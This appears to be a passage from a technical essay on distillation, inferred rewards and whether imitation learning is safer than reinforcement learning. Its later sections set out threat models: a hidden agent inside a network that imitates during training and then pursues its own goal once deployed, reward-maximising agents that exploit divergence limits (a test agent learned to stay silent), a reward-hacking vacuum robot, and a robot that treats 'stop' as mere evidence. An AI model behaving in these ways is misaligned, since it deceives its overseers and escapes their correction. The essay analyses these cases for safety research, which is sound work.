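The distilled model did better on every test without any reinforcement learning of its own. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which is reasonable if the teacher already exists. It also can't show how to train a model stronger than any available teacher, which DeepSeek expects to require larger models and more reinforcement learning.

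A developer can also mix a teacher's solutions into reinforcement learning. When all 16 of the model's answers to a hard question are wrong, the developer can replace one with a correct solution from a teacher. That solution then gets an advantage of 3.87 and the other 15 answers get −0.26, so the question contributes to the update. GRPO is designed for answers that the model wrote itself, so the update also needs a correction for the teacher's solution, which came from a different policy. A simpler option is to add the ordinary cloning loss on the teacher's solutions to the reinforcement-learning loss, much as Hester and colleagues added a loss on demonstrated actions to Q-learning.

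### A teacher that marks the student's own text

Like other cloning, distillation doesn't prepare the student for the texts that its own mistakes lead to. *On-policy distillation* has the student write and the teacher mark. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the procedure:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and calculates the probability it would have given each token.
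3. Each token gets the reward log π_T − log π, where π_T is the teacher's probability and π the student's.
4. Reinforcement learning makes tokens with high rewards more probable.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is −3.9 when the teacher gives it 0.01 and +0.59 when the teacher gives it 0.9. In one of the company's examples, a question asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as pure arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalizes the tokens that start the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows predictably from the preceding tokens.

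Thinking Machines names DAgger as an inspiration for on-policy distillation, because in both methods the demonstrator responds to states that the learner reached. This is laborious for people, but a teacher model can score every token of an answer in one pass. Unlike DAgger, which trains the learner to imitate the labels from all rounds, on-policy distillation uses the scores as rewards for the student's latest text.

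The reward is also log π_T, which unrestricted adversarial IRL infers, plus an entropy bonus. Here the teacher's probabilities are available, so they don't need to be inferred.

On-policy distillation can save a lot of computing. Thinking Machines cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, who started from a distilled model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own replication, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to go from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 questions. It extrapolates that ordinary distillation would have required an increase from 400,000 questions to about two million for the same gain.

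Several developers now use the method. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training software that can use the teacher's marks alone or combine them with a task reward. In a test without a task reward, the student picked up its teacher's shorter reasoning while its own performance stayed the same.

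### When the teacher doesn't help

A student model can learn less from a teacher with higher scores. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model distilled from R1 with each of two teachers. One was the same small model after further reinforcement learning. The other was a larger model, also distilled from R1, with slightly higher scores than the first teacher. The student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and the first teacher, but it didn't improve at all with the larger one.

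They then made the improved small model the student. When its own earlier version was the teacher, it lost everything that reinforcement learning had added. The same happened when the larger model was the teacher, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student. Thinking Machines calls this kind of reward "unhackable", because a student can only score well by writing what the teacher would probably write, but for the same reason the reward penalises an improvement that the teacher doesn't share.

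The larger teacher's marks did contain information about correctness. When comparing a correct and an incorrect answer from the original student, the larger teacher gave the correct one a higher average mark about three times in four, as did the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the marks for individual tokens pulled the student in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they have not tested this.

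The teacher is also less useful on long answers. When it took over a student's solution after 1,000 tokens, it was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points more accurate. By then the teacher is continuing a text unlike its own, and the marks it gives also become less reliable. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable in the later stages when the limit was 10,000 or more.

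A model can be its own teacher if the teaching copy is given the solution to the problem. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models trained to reason before answering and found that it worsened long reasoning. A possible reason is that a teacher given the solution doesn't need to search for it, so it may poorly score the checking and backtracking that the student needs.

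The choice of divergence also affects how strongly a student is penalized for losing some of the teacher's variety. Suppose a teacher starts a proof in one of two ways, each half the time, and the student always uses the first. The cloning loss on the teacher's proofs is infinite, because the student gives half of them zero probability. On-policy distillation gives an average penalty of only log 2, or 0.69. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) adds a cloning-style term where the teacher is uncertain. On six sets of mathematics problems, this raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, with the largest gain for the largest student.

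### Whether the starting model sets a limit

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes writes, so the starting model might limit what training can find. In support of this, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in early attempts, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME under reinforcement learning and repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. DeepSeek also notes that R1's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so even R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from another model's demonstrations.

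On-policy distillation is similarly limited. Thinking Machines says that it chooses among behaviours the model already has, whereas cloning can teach a model to use tokens it would never have produced. Li and colleagues found that a student that went straight to on-policy distillation never caught up with one that was first fine-tuned on 200,000 of the teacher's solutions. The fine-tuned student had also received more training, so its lead doesn't come only from a better starting point.

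However, other evidence shows that a small model can improve without reasoning demonstrations, so size alone does not explain the earlier failures. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model dating from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, so the original training data could not have included such a model's reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its original developer had trained to follow instructions. The experiments by Li and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning can add something a larger model from the same family lacks, since only the teacher with further reinforcement learning produced useful demonstrations.

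Higher scores alone don't show that reinforcement learning found something new. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, it has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64. Raising the 2% to 80% makes the model far more useful, but it could already find the solution. To show that training found something new, a researcher would need problems that the trained model solves and the starting model fails even after a very large number of attempts. A fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can find also seems unlikely if training alternates between stages, as R1's did, because each round of fine-tuning can give the next round of reinforcement learning a new starting point.

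### Inferring a reward from good answers

Mathematics and programming have automatic checkers, but most writing doesn't. Sun and van der Schaar infer a reward from demonstrations instead. They train a classifier D to estimate the probability that an answer came from the demonstrator rather than the model, and use

r = log D − log(1 − D)

as the reward for the whole answer. With the best possible classifier, this equals the log-probability of the answer under the demonstrator minus its log-probability under the model.

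A classifier trained to distinguish demonstrations from the learner's answers can use any difference between them. If the demonstrator is GPT-4 and the learner is a much smaller model, verb choice or formatting may be enough to tell them apart, and then the reward measures style. Sun and van der Schaar therefore leave the demonstrations out of the classifier's training data. They fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from those of the original model. Both models come from the same network, so the classifier has to rely on what fine-tuning changed, and the reward favours further change in the same direction.

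This approach was tested on requests from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. The fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each request, and the one with the highest inferred reward was selected. GPT-4 then compared that answer with one from plain fine-tuning.

| Opponent of the inferred reward | Task | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
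| Plain fine-tuning | Harmlessness | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | Helpfulness | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Reward learned from human preferences | Harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Reward learned from human preferences | Helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The inferred reward clearly identified better answers, and did about as well as a reward learned from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The comparison with plain fine-tuning gives the inferred reward an advantage, though, because choosing from several answers takes more computation than writing one. GPT-4 also both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so its ratings may have favored answers that resembled its own.

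Selecting from a model's answers is also only mild optimisation, because the fine-tuned model would write every candidate anyway. Reinforcement learning can move the model towards answers that the classifier was not trained on and wrongly scores highly. GAIL guards against this by retraining its discriminator on the learner's latest behaviour, but Sun and van der Schaar avoid this because it is unstable and takes a lot of computation. Their results therefore don't show that the inferred reward would remain reliable under strong optimisation.

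DeepSeek's experience with another learned reward is a reason for doubt. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that another model had ranked. During reinforcement learning, the reward kept rising while the language model got worse at solving programming problems. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

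A demonstration can also serve as a reference answer against which a language model judges whether the learner's answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this method resists exploitation well when the right answer is a short phrase or sentence, but is of limited use for long or open-ended writing. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied mainly on human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

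On-policy distillation needs no checker either. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it before the usual fine-tuning stage. The student continues passages from its ordinary training text, and a fixed teacher scores the continuations. This provides a reward for any kind of text, but the reward measures only how well a continuation matches what the teacher would have written.

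## Copying behaviour or pursuing inferred goals

An agent that copies a person also copies the person's mistakes, while one that pursues an inferred reward can avoid them but can also do things that no person ever did. Such behaviour could be dangerous in a very capable agent, so some researchers see imitation as the safer approach.

### The copycat

Christiano's essay *Against mimicry* examines whether imitation is safe. It describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does that, as if the user were operating it by remote control. A copycat won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would, and this assurance doesn't require anyone to write down a correct reward function.

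Christiano thinks this idea is more sensible than it first appears, but seriously flawed. His objection, which also underlies his example of the video-game star, is that the learner may be unable to do what the person does. Suppose a person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the aim is to be as similar to the person as possible, how often should the robot fail?

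| How often the robot fails | KL divergence, robot to person | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Total variation distance | Chance that both do the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Infinite | 0.693 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | Infinite | 0.658 | 0.95 | 0.25% |
| 50% | Infinite | 0.609 | 0.95 | 2.5% |
| Always | 3.0 | 0.593 | 0.95 | 5% |

The KL divergence from robot to person is infinite if the robot ever does something the person never does, such as stacking slowly. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, also falls steadily as the robot fails more often. The log loss from behaviour cloning is infinite for all robots that can't stack quickly, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

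Total variation is 0.95 for every failure rate from 5% upwards, so a robot that fails as often as the person scores no better than one that always fails. The user presumably wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly every time, but that behaviour never appears in the recordings and gets the worst possible score in every column.

A designer could use a measure of similarity that ignores speed. The robot would then match the person exactly by failing 5% of the time. But the designer would have to know that speed doesn't matter, and the recordings don't show that.

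In the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, one participant replies that a good enough predictor will learn all of the person's behaviour that it is able to learn. The participant adds that wanting it simply to solve the task is just wishing for a safe general AI. This reply is stronger for language models than for robots, because a language model can output any text that a person can type. But a person's failed proofs may be easier to imitate than the successful ones for a model that can't yet write correct proofs.

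### Meeting the learner halfway

To solve this problem, Christiano proposes in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that the demonstrator adapt to the learner. Hugh is again the demonstrator, Arthur the learner and Eva the classifier. Arthur still tries to look like Hugh, but Hugh now also tries to look like Arthur while completing the task. In the block-stacking example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds. Arthur could then copy him by stacking slowly, and Eva could not tell them apart.

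Arthur is rewarded only for fooling Eva, not for the effects of his actions on the world, and Hugh makes all the decisions about how to complete the task. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she can take it as a sign that Arthur chose it, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid such actions.

To keep the labour manageable, Arthur would usually act alone. Occasionally, the system would pause before carrying out his action and prompt Hugh to choose one without seeing Arthur's. Eva would then guess which action was whose, and Arthur would gain a point if she was wrong and lose one if she was right. Since any decision might be checked, Arthur should make each one as if it will be.

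The method can teach only what Hugh and Arthur can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur can't learn to cross the room, although each could cross it alone. Hugh also needs to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur, so she has to explain her judgements or give him enough feedback to learn by trial and error. A participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* considers the method no better than plain imitation. That seems too harsh for the blocks example, where the method turns a robot that always fails into one that always succeeds. But it does so by slowing Hugh down, and it offers no way to exceed him.

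### Copying a person who has assistants

Christiano proposes training agents to exceed human ability by having them imitate a person who is helped by earlier AI systems. For example, one system might learn basic movements. A person could then use it to demonstrate a complex task, and a second system could learn from those demonstrations how to sequence the movements. Each new system can then assist the person in the next round.

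Ability grows only if the assistants' help adds more than copying loses. If assistants double what a person can do and each copy retains 90% of that, ability grows by a factor of 1.8 per round, or about 19 over five rounds. If assistants add only 5%, with the same retention, ability shrinks by 5.5% per round.

The copycat's safety argument also becomes weaker with each round, because it now supports only the claim that the agent will do nothing the *assisted* person would not do, and that person may act on bad advice from an earlier copy. Christiano says he is uncertain how often such a process would work when combined with meeting halfway. *Just Imitate Humans?* also raises the practical problem that if the person always manages a team of copies, the training data will contain no examples of anyone doing the subordinate jobs, such as preparing a good spreadsheet for the manager.

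### Whether an advanced imitator could cause human extinction

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even very advanced imitators are unlikely to cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they did, so an imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation. Because training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how it would end up so different from them.

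This argument is about extinction and doesn't rule out lesser harms. People lie, steal and start wars, and an accurate copy could do the same. No recording shows what a person would do with total control, because nobody has had it. This could matter for the plan in *Just Imitate Humans?*, which is to run many copies of people at much faster than human speed to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Together, the copies might have more power than anyone whose behaviour they were trained on.

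Cohen and Hutter answer six opposing arguments. Most of them suggest that something inside the imitator could have goals that the demonstrators don't share.

David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that because people plan, a good imitator should learn some planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. For example, it might learn to plan further ahead than people do. If every recorded task takes less than a day, someone who plans a week ahead and someone who plans a century ahead may choose the same actions. The difference would appear only in a longer task, where the imitator might seek resources or control as a means to its distant goal. Krueger notes that the errors might be harmless, and says he is very uncertain how much the problem matters.

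Cohen and Hutter reply that training data from people would quickly rule out such an unlimited planner, since it would often try to take over the world and no person in the data does. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a participant calls a similar reply "a very good argument" but doubts that it applies to neural networks. A network might discover general planning before it learns the limits of human planning, and be dangerous until it does. In pure imitation, developers can avoid much of that danger by not letting the network act until training is finished. They still have to make sure that the recordings include tasks long enough to show the limits of human planning.

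In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even a superintelligence that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what information to acquire. Cohen and Hutter consider the same argument for an imitator. Some part of the imitator might direct its attention, with accurate prediction as its goal, and seize control of the world to predict better. They reply that this part has no reason to model its choices as affecting the world. In training, those choices have only affected the calculation of one prediction, and a model of that calculation alone is simpler than one that also includes the computer and the planet. Their reply is persuasive as long as the training data are fixed recordings. If developers retrain the imitator on data that its own earlier actions influenced, its choices have visible effects outside the calculation.

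Yudkowsky also pointed out in 2023 that a system able to simulate someone reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability somewhere. Cohen and Hutter accept this but say that a planning routine only returns a plan. If the imitator works out how a person would set up a computer factory by email, the factory won't be built unless something sends the emails. An imitator connected to an email account could send them, but they would be the emails a person would have sent.

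In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an AI reads about a fictional evil AI called Clippy and considers whether it might be Clippy. It gives this a probability of 0.001%, but Clippy's potential reward is so large that the AI starts to act like Clippy, which it then takes as further evidence that it is Clippy. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator playing a superintelligence would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan that would take over the world. The reply is sound for plans beyond any human's ability, though an imitator playing a villain could still commit ordinary crimes. The story's AI is also trained on reward, not just prediction. Without the reward, a 0.001% chance of being Clippy would have little influence on its behaviour.

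Christiano's 2016 argument concerns *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs simulate whole universes, some of which could contain intelligent beings. If those beings worked out that someone was using their universe to make predictions, they could make it output accurate predictions for a long time and then a false one when it suited them. Mark Xu guesses in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that describing such a universe might take 10 to 1,000 bytes, whereas the data behind an important decision would contain about a million bytes.

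Cohen and Hutter object that these beings would have to guess which world they were being used to predict. A program that picks a world in the same way, without first simulating the beings, would be shorter and make the same correct predictions. Christiano and Cohen argued about a related point in the comments on Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). Christiano thinks the beings have an advantage because they can put their message where a short program would read it, while a real camera sits in an arbitrary place that takes many bits to specify. Cohen answers that the beings can't know where a program would read. They did not agree, but the dispute has little bearing on current imitators, since no neural network could simulate a universe to make its predictions.

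Neural networks are the subject of the last argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on reinforcement learning. A network might contain an agent with its own goal, which imitates people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursues that goal once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter give two replies:

- **The agent would need unnecessary beliefs.** To scheme like this, it has to believe that it will still exist after the next training update. Predicting what a person does requires no such belief.
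- **Training would wear the agent away.** During training, all the agent does is approve the output of whatever part of the network imitates people. A constant "yes" would do as well, so updates should put the agent's parameters to better use.

Neither reply is conclusive. A language model's training text can include descriptions of how developers train and deploy language models, so the model may learn the relevant facts by predicting that text. Cohen and Hutter also admit that their second reply depends on the network's design and is harder to make when the same parameters are used for several purposes. Language models reuse their parameters at every position in a text. Still, such an agent is possible but not necessarily likely, and Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that it might arise.

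Safe imitators would also have to be developed before dangerous reinforcement learners. A participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* argues that the reinforcement learners might come first, because an imitator must reproduce many human quirks irrelevant to the task, while a reinforcement learner can ignore them. The reply in the discussion is that taking over the world would require a detailed model of how people think strategically, and that this is also the hardest part of imitating them.

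### When developers train the copy on reward

Cohen and Hutter do not extend their case to reinforcement learning, which makes an agent as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Their argument therefore no longer applies once a copied policy is trained further on reward, which is how developers usually train language models.

A common safeguard is to penalise the KL divergence from the trained agent to the copied policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows why this may fail. If the penalty used the demonstrator's real action probabilities, any action that the demonstrator would never take would make it infinite. But a copy trained on limited data can't rule out every such action. If the copy gives one of them a probability of 1 in 22,000, an agent that always takes that action has an infinite divergence from the demonstrator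 but a divergence of only ln 22,000 ≈ 10 from the copy.

More data helps surprisingly little. Cohen and colleagues prove this for a copy that uses Solomonoff induction, with the following reasoning:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator well, and choose a simple event that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and from then on predicts that the demonstrator will maximise the agent's reward.
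3. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data favours the first over the second. Only the second program's extra length counts against it.

If the extra length is 15 bits, the second program has 1/32,768 of the first one's weight. An agent can wait for the event and then maximise its reward for any length of time, with a total loss of about 15 × ln 2 = 10.4. More data can help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and the proof shows that this number falls extremely slowly.

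Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a real language model can be exploited in this way. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. They limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 per conversation. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once the teacher had been silent for a while, silence was also likely under the original model. In comparisons judged by another language model, the original teacher was preferred 88.7% of the time over this agent and 84.7% of the time over agents limited to 10.

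The test shows that a limit on divergence can still allow an agent to behave in ways that the people in the training data almost never would. But it involved six trained agents and a crude reward, and the resulting behaviour, a teacher staying silent, was not catastrophic. It also doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem relies on reward maximisation itself being simple, whereas the agents reached silence easily because silence is a simple pattern.

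The proposed remedy is a more cautious copy that keeps several plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one explanation assigns actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and another assigns 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The copy uses 0.7, 0.1 and 0, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks the demonstrator for help. These requests become rare over time. If the true explanation is among those it keeps, the copy never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent that stays close to the copy stays at least as close to the demonstrator. However, Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to calculate such a copy for a large model, and they accept that the method would limit how far an agent could exceed human performance.

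### What an inferred goal adds

Giving the robot a reward of 1 for a finished tower solves the block-stacking problem. The robot stacks slowly every time, although nobody has shown it how. With a faster arm, it could also outperform the person. Christiano calls maximising reward in this way a sensible response to the failure of mimicry, and the only well-understood one.

The robot still has to infer the right reward. Suppose the person also dislikes spending time, so that each second lowers the reward by 0.2, and that a collapse takes two seconds. Stacking in three seconds is then worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and a collapse is worth −0.4, so the person prefers to stack. The robot needs ten seconds to stack, which is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so it should knock the blocks over. If each second lowers the reward by only 0.05, slow stacking is worth 0.5 and the robot should stack. The person's preference for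 stacking fits both rewards. The same ambiguity can make a reward fail when the dynamics change, and it is worse when the planner is unknown.

A capable agent also searches for behaviour that scores highly, so it tends to find where the inferred reward is wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. A robot could infer the same reward from watching people clean, because ordinary cleaning doesn't expose the flaw, whereas one that copied their actions would just vacuum the floor.

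### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should never treat its inferred reward as final. They also point out that it shouldn't adopt a person's reward as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), also called an assistance game, a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward parameters θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human act.

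This gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| What the human makes | Value of the human's items | What the robot then makes | Value of the robot's items |
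|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

The robot in this table assumes that the human acts as if alone, as most IRL methods do. A human acting this way would make two staples, and the robot would overestimate the human's preference for staples. Making one of each lowers the human's own result by 0.02 but raises the robot's by 4.1. In a simulated navigation task, demonstrations chosen to teach also led the robot to better rewards than demonstrations chosen to collect the most reward. The demonstrators were programs, so it is less clear how well people would teach.

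Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to ask about θ. Before it has seen anything, its best option is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it first learned θ exactly, it would earn 67.8 on average, so a truthful answer is worth up to 17.8. A robot that was certain θ was 0.5 would gain nothing from asking and might not wait for an answer.

The main objection to CIRL is that this protection can disappear before the robot has learned what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise the reward for its average estimate of θ. Suppose the robot infers from two staples that θ is between 0 and 1/3. Its average estimate is 1/6, so it makes 90 staples, just as a robot certain of that value would. It has no reason to ask first, because 90 staples is the best choice for every θ in that range.

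The robot could be wrong, however. The human may have made two staples only because the paperclip machine was jammed, or may care about something that θ leaves out, such as the noise of the machines. If the human then tells the robot to stop, the robot can only interpret this as more evidence about paperclips and staples. CIRL therefore still needs a good model of how people choose actions and a set of possible rewards that includes the right one.

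Calculating good policies for these games is also hard. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier work used small grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible rewards, and scales to a task with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) says full planning is still too slow to do while a robot is running, and gives an exact solution for problems where the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated interactions and guarantees their total reward relative to a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned.

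When a robot serves several people, they may have reasons to mislead it. If it maximises the sum of their rewards, someone who mildly prefers staples could gain by pretending to want only staples. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting in which people demonstrate their preferences by making choices that also affect their own rewards. Misleading the robot then lowers a person's own reward during the demonstration, which reduces the incentive to do it.
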